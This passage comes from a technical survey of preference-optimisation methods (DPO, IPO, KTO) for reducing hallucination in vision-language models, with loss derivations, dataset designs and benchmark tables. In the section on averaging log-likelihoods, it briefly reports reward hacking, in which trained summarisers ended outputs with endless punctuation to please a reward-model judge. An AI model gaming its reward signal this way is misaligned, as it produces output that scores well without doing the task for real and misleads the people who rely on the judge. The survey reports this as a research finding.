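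The last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 at a margin of 5 and below 0.01 at a margin of 50. If the policy has a pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −5, the factor is 0.622. Training therefore focuses mainly on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this factor.

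But the factor never reaches zero. If 73% of annotators prefer the true caption, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 10. If all of them prefer it, a wider margin always lowers the loss, which leads to the overfitting that IPO addresses.

DPO gives every word in a pair the same weight. Both captions begin with "A dog" in the same context, so the gradients for those words cancel. After those words, the update lowers the probability of every word in the false caption, including "along a beach", which is true.

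### A lower loss with a less likely true answer

The loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios and on nothing else. Training can widen that difference by making the true caption more probable, but it can also make both captions less probable and the false one much more so:

| | Log-ratio of the true caption | Log-ratio of the false caption | Margin | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
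| First policy | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Second policy | −4 | −20 | 16 | 0.184 |

By this measure the second policy is far better, but it makes the true caption only about one fifty-fifth as probable as it was under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gave each caption a probability of 10%. The first policy then produces the true caption 74% of the time, while the second produces it 0.2% of the time and the false one almost never. Under the second policy, nearly all of the two captions' original combined 20% has gone to other answers. Neither the pair nor the loss contains any information about those answers, which might be true or might describe a dog and a boat.

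RLHF partly limits drift on answers outside the preference data, because the reward model scores answers the current policy generates and PPO applies the KL penalty to them. In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the log-ratios of the two stored answers in each pair, and no term measures how far the policy has moved on other answers.

The model uses much the same parameters for two similar captions, so an update that makes one less probable can easily do the same to the other. Pairs about hallucination are often this similar, since the best way to isolate an error is to change a few words and keep the rest. The usual remedy is to add a term to the loss that keeps the chosen answer probable or keeps the policy close to ordinary text, such as the anchor in mDPO, a variant of DPO for images.

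### Pairs from corrected descriptions

DPO shifts most of the design work from the algorithm to the data. A pair of answers teaches a model to avoid hallucination only if the answers differ mainly in accuracy. Early projects got this wrong in several ways.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one of the first sets of such pairs for their method, HA-DPO. They had a vision-language model write detailed descriptions of 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have described many regions of each image. GPT-4 then compared each description with the human annotations and corrected the false statements. The original description became the rejected answer and the corrected version became the chosen one.

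Training on these pairs made the model's sentences steadily less fluent, until it repeated a single word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style. The rejected answers were in the model's own words and the chosen ones partly in GPT-4's, so DPO could widen the margin between them by teaching the model to write like GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 rewrite both answers, keeping the errors in one and the corrections in the other. Three rewrites per image gave 6,000 descriptions of each kind, and questions and answers based on them brought the total to about 16,000 pairs.

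They trained three models and tested them on POPE and on detailed descriptions of another 200 images. GPT-4 measured the share of sentences in the descriptions that contained a hallucination. The POPE figures here are for the adversarial questions.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | POPE F1 | Sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 98.4% → 52.7% | 67.2 → 76.3 | 47.3% → 44.4% |
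| InstructBLIP-13B | 69.4% → 55.4% | 78.6 → 81.7 | 51.2% → 49.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.2% | 81.8 → 82.5 | 36.7% → 34.0% |

The paper's headline result is a 35-point rise in MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions. Before training, the model answered yes to nearly every question, so correcting that bias accounted for much of the gain. On free-form descriptions, all three models improved by only two or three points.

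RLHF-V avoids the problem of style by having people correct only the false segments of the model's answers and leave the rest of the wording as it was. Yu and colleagues also objected to ranking, using the example of two descriptions of a clock tower that give the time as 11:50 and about 11:20 when the clock shows 15:26. Annotators struggle to decide which description is better, and neither choice would teach the model the right time, whereas a correction does. The answers in their 1,400 pairs average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

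Yu and colleagues also changed the loss so that corrected words count for more. Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer. RLHF-V replaces that sum with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{changed}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones, so a long answer does not count for more than a short one. In the nine-word caption "A dog and a child run along a beach", the phrase "and a child" makes up a third of the words but, with the weights, 15/21 of the score, or 71%.

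The base model was Muffin, a 13B vision-language model. On Object HalBench, the share of its descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. When people checked 146 answers for errors of every kind, the share with a hallucination fell less, from 74.7% to 55.5%, though errors of position and number also became less frequent.

The weighted loss explains little of this fall. With plain DPO on the same pairs, the share in the human check was 57.5%, a difference of about three answers. Before the preference stage, Yu and colleagues had trained Muffin on a large set of questions about images with human answers. This step alone accounts for half of the total fall, bringing the share down to 65.1%. Training on 200 of the corrections reduced hallucination about as much as training on 2,200 rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. Yu and colleagues later used the same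 approach for OmniLMM-12B, a stronger model. On Object HalBench, 4.5% of its object mentions were false, compared with 7.5% for RLHF-V.

### Pairs from injected errors

Correcting an answer requires a person or a strong model to find the errors, so it is easier to start with a good answer and add errors to it. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) did this in a method called POVID. It took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's supervised training data and used the existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V then wrote the rejected answers by adding objects that often appear with those in the image, changing attributes such as colour, and altering the relations between objects. For reasoning questions, it put mistakes into the reasoning.

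A mistake that GPT-4V thinks plausible may not be one that the model in training would make. POVID therefore has a second source of rejected answers. During training, the policy sees a copy of the image with added noise and predicts each next word from the words of the chosen answer so far. The noise weakens the visual evidence, and the model falls back on what usually goes together. In one illustration, the text so far mentions a knife, and the clean image shows a plate beside it. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than "plate". With heavy noise, the top prediction is "pixel", so the amount of noise matters. The loss combines both rejected answers:

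$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,h(y_w) - \beta_1\,h(y_{\text{injected}}) - \beta_2\,h_{\text{noised}}(y_{\text{noised}})\big)$$

The last log-ratio uses the noised image as input. This departs from the derivation, because $Z(x)$ cancels only if all the answers share one input and one weight. The formula is therefore a heuristic and is not guaranteed to lead to the optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

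Zhou and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which took six hours on a single GPU. They also ran plain DPO on the same model with three earlier datasets, so their results are partly a comparison of data:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8% |
| VLFeedback (preferences from an AI judge) | 56.3% |
| LLaVA-RLHF's human rankings | 54.0% |
| RLHF-V's human corrections | 44.6% |
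| POVID, injected errors only | 39.6% |
| POVID, noised images only | 50.4% |
| POVID, both | 31.8% |

Pairs that differ in specific errors did better than pairs based on overall rankings, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding. The datasets also differ greatly in size, so the order within each group is less meaningful. The POPE score barely changed, from 85.9 to 86.9.

One weakness of the recipe is that the chosen answers can be false, and training then makes the model more confident in them. A language model wrote LLaVA's supervised data from text annotations without seeing the images, and Yu and colleagues point out that such data already includes hallucinations.

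### Pairs ranked by a metric

By 2025, researchers could build pairs with no human labels and no proprietary model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHAIR-DPO, which samples two answers from the model for each prompt and runs an object detector on the image. It then computes a per-object CHAIR score for each answer, treating the detector's list of objects as correct. The answer with the lower score becomes the chosen one.

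For the photograph of the dog, this ranks the two captions correctly. But "A dog sleeps on a beach" would score as well as the true caption even if the dog is running, because CHAIR covers only objects. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded all ties, which removed almost 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The filter improved most results, but it also means the training labels never penalise a wrong action or colour unless it comes with a wrong object.

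Their comparison puts CHAIR-DPO beside HA-DPO and POVID on the same base model:

| Model | AMBER, mentioned objects that are absent | AMBER, present objects mentioned | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 51.7% | 35.0% | 47.4% |
| POVID | 7.4% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 50.7% |
| HA-DPO | 6.7% | 49.8% | 30.9% | 39.9% |
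| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.8% | 48.7% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 3.2% | 47.4% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 3.0% | 46.6% | 14.7% | 8.6% |

With a smaller $\beta$, the policy needs a wider margin to reach the same loss, so it moves further from the reference model. Each reduction in $\beta$ lowers hallucination, but also the share of real objects that the model mentions. In one published example, the original model describes a woman painting a wall and invents two people and a chair. After training, the model no longer mentions them, but it also leaves out a couch that the researchers had not marked as an error.

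Lowering $\beta$ does not always reduce hallucination. Zhao and colleagues tried six values on MiniGPT-4 and got the lowest share of hallucinated sentences at 0.6 (51.4%), compared with 57.2% at 0.3 and 56.7% at 1.0. They found that training was unstable when $\beta$ was too low. The best value evidently depends on the model and the answer pairs.

CHAIR-DPO has an advantage in this table because its training signal and the tests both count objects. Even so, it did far better than HA-DPO with a simpler procedure. One plausible reason is that the model itself wrote both answers in each pair, so the pairs contained errors it makes and were in its own style. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO also address the mismatch between model and data. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) goes further. It uses a trained classifier to pick the chosen and rejected answers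 by their probability of hallucination, and the policy then generates new answers for another round.

These results are all for LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Even before SCAPO training, the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B named fewer absent objects on AMBER (4.9%) and more of the objects present. A better base model therefore achieved much of what DPO did for the older one, without the loss of coverage.

### Aiming the loss at the wrong words

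DPO compares whole answers, even though a hallucination is usually only a few words long. RLHF-V's weighting was an early attempt to address this. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) went further by removing the words outside the hallucinated phrases from the comparison.

The false answer in each pair is the correct answer with some phrases replaced. For example, "a young man in a white shirt" might become "a young woman in a black dress". The replacements are either things that often occur together with the true ones in a large image collection or suggestions from a language model. For yes/no questions, the false answer is the opposite one. Because each false phrase has a true counterpart, the loss can compare "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress", and it lowers the probability of the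 false phrase relative to the true one. A second term measures the KL divergence from the reference model word by word.

That second term addresses the weakness described earlier, that plain DPO does nothing to keep the rest of the answer from changing. The term increases the loss whenever the word probabilities drift. Sarkar and colleagues report that models trained with HA-DPO move substantially further from their starting point than their own models, called HALVA.

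HALVA reduces the hallucination rate on descriptions by up to 4.2%, a modest gain. In Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison on AMBER, it lowers the share of objects mentioned by LLaVA-1.5-7B that are absent from the image from 7.6% to 6.6%, about as much as HA-DPO does. It also raises the share of present objects that the model mentions from 51.7% to 53.0%, while HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO lower it. This fits the method's aim of removing errors while changing little else.

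The substitutes may also limit it, since they are guesses about what a model might get wrong. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) describes a direct test using SANTA, a method whose false captions reflect the model's own tendencies. When the researchers replaced these with captions GPT-4o had written in HALVA's manner, results got worse for both objects and actions.

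### Weighting errors by severity

In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize DPO for treating trivial slips and persistent fabrications alike. Their method, HD-DPO, first selects images that are likely to provoke errors. It adds noise to each image and compares the model's descriptions before and after. It keeps the image if the noise makes the description much less certain and a much worse match for the picture. This reduced 23,000 images to 5,000. GPT-4V then corrected the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible and labelled each error by type.

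The severity of a false sentence depends on how hard it is for the model to recognise the mistake. The researchers show the model its own sentence and ask whether it contains a hallucination:

- If the model says yes, the sentence scores 0.5.
- If it agrees only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, the score is 1.
- If it still sees no error, the score is 1.5.

They multiply this by a second number, which is 1 for a single type of error and rises by 0.5 for each further type, with an extra factor of 1.2 if an object is wrong. Suppose the model insists that there is a child on the beach even after the explanation. The sentence then scores $1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8$. A wrong colour that the model recognises at once scores 0.5. The average over an answer's false sentences, weighted by length, is its severity $s$, which enters the loss as a multiplier on the rejected answer:

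$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - s\,\beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

With log-ratios of +2 and −3, $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 1.8$, the loss is 0.390, compared with 0.474 when $s = 1$. The gradient on the rejected caption grows by about half, and the gradient on the chosen one shrinks slightly. For severe errors, the formula therefore pushes the false caption's probability down more strongly than it pushes the true one's up. It does not prevent the true caption from becoming less likely, and $Z(x)$ cancels only when $s = 1$.

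HD-DPO also multiplies the visual features of the regions concerned by $s$ during training, so that severe errors draw more attention to the relevant part of the image. Xu and colleagues added the components one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Version | AMBER, mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 47.3% | 58% |
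| Plain DPO, random images | 2.6% | 6.1% | 51% |
| Plain DPO, selected images | 2.5% | 5.6% | 49% |
| With severity in the loss | 2.1% | 4.5% | 44% |
| With severity in the image features too | 2.0% | 4.1% | 41% |

Plain DPO with 5,000 ordinary corrections achieved almost all of the reduction in invented objects. The severity weights helped more on MMHal-Bench, which also covers other errors, although five points there are only about five answers. The gains were smaller for InternLM-XComposer2, a stronger model. Its share of captions with an invented object fell from 9.3% to 5.0%, and its MMHal-Bench figure fell from 33% to 30%.

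HA-DPO also relied on corrections from a GPT-4 model, but it achieved much less on LLaVA-1.5 than plain DPO did here. Xu and colleagues kept the model's own wording by making minimal edits, while HA-DPO rewrote both answers. Xu and colleagues also used a corrector that could see the image. Either change could explain the difference. Scores for the same method also vary between papers: Xu and colleagues put POVID at 5.6% absent objects on AMBER, and Compagnoni and colleagues at 7.4%. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the real objects their models still mention, so some of the fall to 2.0% may come from describing less of the image.

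Their last experiment varied the type of error in the training pairs, using 1,000 examples of each. Pairs about objects reduced the share of captions with invented objects the most, from 47.3% to 36.7%, while pairs about actions reduced it the least, to 43.0%. Pairs about attributes reduced it to 37.7% but left the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench unchanged at 58%.

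## IPO: stop widening the gap at a fixed margin

DPO keeps widening the margin on a pair even when everyone agrees on it, because a wider margin always lowers the loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this to the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF also uses. Their alternative, IPO, drops that model and trains each pair towards a fixed margin.

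### One objective behind RLHF and DPO

Azar and colleagues start from the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The policy's answer $y$ competes with an answer $y'$ from $\mu$, the distribution that supplied the answers in the preference data. A function $\Psi$, which never decreases, turns the probability of winning into a value. The policy maximises the average value minus a KL penalty:

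$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ plays the part that $\beta$ plays in RLHF and DPO.

RLHF and DPO both correspond to setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives the reward in RLHF's objective, $r(y)$, minus a constant. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

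Log-odds magnify small differences in probability near 0% and 100%. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its value. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though the chance has risen by less than one percentage point, and at 100% the value is infinite.

### When one answer always wins

Suppose every annotator prefers "A dog runs along a beach" to the caption that adds a child. The Bradley-Terry model can match this preference only with an infinite difference in reward. No finite KL penalty weight $\tau$ can offset an infinite difference, so the optimal policy gives the false caption zero probability.

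Small samples often produce unanimous preferences even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer the true caption, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator always produces a unanimous result. Azar and colleagues add that when there are many possible answers and few comparisons, some answers will never win any. DPO then pushes their probability towards zero on very little evidence.

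"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF is likely to overfit less than DPO. A reward model never reaches infinite rewards in practice, and developers usually regularise it, so it underestimates the gap between the two answers. This error helps keep the policy near the reference model. DPO loses that protection, though developers can still stop training early.

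The IPO paper's experiments support its theory, but they are very small and none used a language model. One had three possible answers and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO ended up always giving the top answer, at every value of $\tau$. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as $\tau$ rose.

### Deriving the squared loss

IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, the identity function, which gives the method its name. An answer's value is now its win rate $P(y \succ \mu)$, the share of comparisons it would win against answers from $\mu$. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

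The optimal policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the win rate in place of the reward. Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from the other again removes $Z(x)$:

$$h(y) - h(y') = \frac{P(y \succ \mu) - P(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

Suppose the two beach captions are the only possible answers, $\mu$ produces them equally often, and the true one always wins. Half of the true caption's comparisons are against itself and each count as half a win, so its win rate is 3/4 and the false caption's is 1/4. The optimal margin is therefore $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau$ is 0.1. If the reference model gave both captions equal probability, the trained policy would choose the true one 99.3% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$ and 62% of the time with $\tau = 1$. The log-odds version gives 100% in both cases.

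A dataset records individual comparisons rather than win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss can use the comparisons directly. For two answers in a given order, the target for the difference in log-ratios is $1/\tau$ if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. The noise in single comparisons averages out if both answers are independent draws from $\mu$.

Each recorded pair supplies two such terms, one for each order. With $m$ for the margin, their average is

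$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right]$$

Other papers scale the formula differently. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as $(\tau m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which has the same minimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses 1 instead of ½, which doubles the target margin for the same $\tau$.

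### The two losses on one pair

With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the losses treat the beach captions as follows:

| Margin | DPO loss | Effect of a DPO update | IPO loss | Effect of an IPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | widens the margin | 25 | widens the margin |
| 5 | 0.474 | widens it | 0 | none |
| 16 | 0.184 | widens it | 121 | narrows it |
| 50 | 0.007 | widens it very slightly | 2,025 | narrows it |

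The first policy in the DPO example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, has a margin of 5, which is exactly IPO's target. The second, with −4 and −20, has a margin of 16, so DPO scores it better than the first and IPO scores it far worse.

Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. A policy with log-ratios of −4 and −9 also has a margin of 5 and a loss of zero, even though it makes the true caption much less likely than before. *C2-DPO* (2025) treats DPO and IPO as variants of one classification problem and finds that such methods can lower the probability of both answers in a pair.

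When annotators disagree, both methods settle at a finite margin:

| Annotators who prefer the true caption | Margin at DPO's minimum | Margin at IPO's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

So the methods differ most on pairs with near-unanimous labels.

### Adding up or averaging over tokens

Long answers tend to have larger log-ratios than short ones, because each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. A 200-token description can therefore reach a fixed target margin of 5 through tiny changes to each token, while a six-word caption needs much larger changes.

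Dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length removes this dependence. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, note that the original IPO paper did not discuss averaging, but that the implementation from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software, uses it. They justify averaging by applying the KL-regularised objective to a length-normalised version of the policy. Averaging also matches supervised fine-tuning, which usually averages its loss over tokens.

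Averaging changes what $\tau$ means. If each word is one token, the true beach caption has a log-ratio of 2 over six tokens, or 0.33 per token, and the false one has −3 over nine tokens, or −0.33. The averaged margin is only 0.67, so a policy that had met the target of 5 exactly now falls far short. When Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a text model, to summarise Reddit posts, the best $\tau$ for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages, which correspond to targets of 50 and about 1.7.

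Averaging gave better summaries for a given length, according to the reward model that served as the judge. But it also led to more reward hacking late in training, when some summaries ended in endless punctuation.

Averaging over tokens may also weaken IPO's limit on pairs about hallucination. For two 200-token descriptions that differ in a few words, an averaged margin of 1.7 corresponds to a summed margin of more than 300. Training may never reach that margin, in which case IPO keeps widening the gap as DPO does.

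### Are hallucination pairs too certain?

Pairs about hallucination usually meet the condition that worries Azar and colleagues, in which one response is always preferred and the data contain no disagreement. When a developer adds a child who isn't in the image to a correct caption, as POVID does, the corrupted version is always the rejected one. A ranking by CHAIR is equally one-sided, because the same object detector always returns the same result.

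This certainty is often justified. Nobody who can see the photograph should prefer the caption with the invented child, and a policy loses nothing by never producing it. But training can keep widening the margin through other differences between the answers, as seems to have happened with style in HA-DPO's first set of pairs. The model can then lose other abilities, or learn to avoid hallucinating only on images like those in the training data.

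Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, looked for such overfitting in 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images and injected errors. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on 90% of the pairs and tracked the implicit rewards on the rest, grouped into four levels of difficulty. Rewards for the easy pairs moved further ahead of those for the hard pairs throughout training. This shows that DPO made the most progress on easy pairs, but progress on held-out pairs is not in itself overfitting. A loss of general ability is stronger evidence. Accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, fell from 62.0% for the original model to 45.3% after DPO.

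### DA-DPO: less pressure on easy pairs

Qiu and colleagues' method estimates how easy each pair is before training. It uses two models that need no further training:

- CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, compares the image with each answer. A large difference between the scores suggests an easy pair.
- LLaVA-1.5 supplies the log-probability of each answer. A large lead for the chosen answer also suggests an easy pair.

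The method converts each difference into a position between 0 and 1 within the dataset. It then averages the two positions, giving more weight to whichever model identifies the chosen answer more reliably. Adding 1 gives a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 (hard) and 2 (easy), which multiplies the margin in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat\beta\,\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Easy pairs get the larger factor, so they reach a low loss sooner. With $\beta = 0.2$, as in the experiments, a factor of 2 makes the push on a pair stronger than a factor of 1 would until the margin reaches about 4.4, and weaker after that. At a margin of 10, the push is about 30% as strong. DA-DPO thus slows the growth of margins on easy pairs, whereas IPO stops it at a set point for all pairs.

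| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| AMBER, present objects mentioned | 51.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | 54.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| GQA accuracy | 62.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |

DA-DPO recovered most of the lost accuracy on GQA and hallucinated less. On the 13B model, DPO increased the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 33.9% to 45.7%, while DA-DPO lowered it to 32.2%.

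The comparison probably overstates how much damage DPO does in general. Qiu and colleagues did not train the 7B DPO model in the table themselves, but used one released by the dataset's creators. When they ran DPO on about 10,000 pairs from each of two other datasets, VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF, GQA accuracy fell only to 59.8% and 60.7%. DA-DPO still lowered the AMBER hallucination rate on both, from 34.5% to 29.7% and from 33.7% to 27.6%.

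There is less evidence that easy pairs are the cause. If they were, removing them should help, but Qiu and colleagues got mixed results when they removed the easiest 10%, 25% and 50%. GQA accuracy rose to between 53% and 56%, while accuracy on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, fell from about 58% to between 50% and 52%. They also ran DPO on each quarter of the data separately. The easiest quarter gave the worst results on Object HalBench when they used CLIP to rate difficulty, but there was no consistent pattern when they used LLaVA. They suspect that the hardest quarter contains mislabelled pairs in which the rejected answer is correct.

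### TARS: changing the prompt during training

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *TARS*, argue that a model trained with DPO overfits by learning to associate particular phrases with chosen answers and then relying on those phrases instead of the image. To counter this, they keep changing parts of the prompt that have little to do with the picture.

TARS uses CLIP to compare each token of the prompt with the image, then masks or replaces the tokens that match it least. In "Please describe the dog on the beach", it might mask "please" and keep "dog" and "beach". The policy then trains on the changed prompt with the usual DPO loss. A second loss, with a weight of 0.1, compares the model's internal representations after a Fourier transform, which separates broad patterns across the sequence from local ones. This loss is meant to preserve the overall meaning while allowing single tokens to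 change.

The method picks tokens by their similarity to the image and does not search for the change to the prompt that raises the loss most. The paper nevertheless presents the method as a contest in which one side looks for the most damaging change and the other trains the policy to withstand it.

With 4,800 pairs from RLHF-V's dataset, the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, present objects mentioned |
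|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.7% |
| DPO | 26.4% | 56.6% |
| DPO with extra generated data (28,800 pairs) | 16.0% | 59.3% |
| TARS without the CLIP selection or the second loss | 18.5% | 55.1% |
| TARS | 13.2% | 59.6% |

Changing prompt tokens without regard to the image gives about 60% of TARS's advantage over DPO, and using more varied data gives a larger share. Both results fit the view that DPO overfits to a small set of fixed pairs. On Object HalBench, however, TARS was only slightly better, with hallucinations in 12.0% of its descriptions compared with 14.0% of DPO's.

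The models in the table trained for only three epochs (passes through the data). In a longer run of 20 epochs, DPO had the lowest training loss but the highest loss on test examples with changed prompts. TARS had a higher training loss than DPO but did better on both changed and unchanged test examples. Its lead on changed prompts is unsurprising, since it trained on them.

Neither DA-DPO nor TARS includes IPO in its comparisons, so it is unclear whether a fixed target would have solved the same problems. It should help with easy pairs, since their margins would stop growing at the target. It would help less with reliance on wording, because a policy can reach a margin of 5 through wording alone.

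### Few vision-language models trained with IPO

Work on multimodal hallucination has rarely used IPO. Qiu and colleagues observe that most multimodal alignment methods use the standard DPO objective. *LPOI* (2025), which trains on ranked lists instead of pairs, is typical in using DPO and mDPO as baselines but not IPO. The few published uses of IPO on models that take images mainly compare it with DPO, on LLaVA 1.6 and on contrastive image-text models such as CLIP.

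Most work developing IPO has focused on text or theory. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes one line of work in which the policy generates new answers during training. Minimising the IPO loss then amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats on average. Another line adds constraints, for example to make a model more helpful while keeping it safe. These results do not show whether IPO reduces hallucination.

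### Slight errors and gross ones

An obvious objection to IPO is that every pair has the same target. When $\tau$ is 0.1, a caption that gets the colour of the dog's collar wrong and one that invents a child should both end up 5 below the true caption. DPO has no fixed target, but its loss doesn't measure how serious an error is either.

Azar and colleagues' theory partly addresses this objection, because the optimal margin depends on win rates across many comparisons. Suppose the data includes all three captions of the beach, and annotators prefer the true one to the one with the wrong collar, and both to the one with the child. Each pair has a target of 5, but no policy can meet all three targets, because putting the collar caption 5 below the true one and the child caption 5 below that would leave the true and child captions 10 apart. The best compromise puts the collar caption 3.3 below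 the true one and the child caption 6.7 below it, so the worse error gets the larger margin.

This works only if the data includes comparisons between slight and gross errors on the same image. Most sets of corrupted captions lack these comparisons because they pair each correct answer with one corrupted version. They also break the condition that both answers come from the same distribution. As a result, each pair has the full target of 5, however slight or gross the error.

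Weighting the pairs does not solve this. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) multiplies each pair's loss, including a version of the IPO loss, by a small model's confidence in the label. Weighting a squared loss changes how strongly training pulls a pair towards its target, but does not change the target. The paper's text experiments also favour the clearest pairs, the opposite of DA-DPO's approach. This may be because the paper's labels come from a weak model and are often wrong when its confidence is low, whereas labels for injected errors are mostly right.

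A more direct solution would be to give each pair its own target. The classification view in *C2-DPO* allows this, since graded ratings can replace the labels "won" and "lost". A pair with an invented child could then have a target of 8, and a pair with a wrong collar a target of 2. This would require ratings like HD-DPO's severity scores, which GPT-4V helped produce.

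## KTO: learn from answers labelled good or bad one at a time

KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need the paired answers that DPO and IPO use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

An earlier experiment had suggested that pairs might be unnecessary. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained language models on stored answers with a version of PPO, using a crude reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. The results matched DPO's for every model except the largest, Llama 30B.

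### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as the amount they expected to win. Its value function is

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the outcome and $z_0$ the reference point. The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. A gain of \$100 has a value of about 58 and a gain of \$200 about 106, so the second \$100 adds less than the first (diminishing sensitivity). A loss of \$100 has a value of about −129, more than twice the size of the value of a \$100 gain (loss aversion).

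In KTO, the outcome is an answer's log-ratio. The exponent in prospect theory's value curve made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with the logistic function, which is steepest at the reference point and flattens out on either side. They also replaced the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 with two adjustable weights, one for good answers and one for bad. They concede that people almost certainly value text differently from money, so the case for KTO depends more on its results than on the psychology.

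### The loss for a single answer

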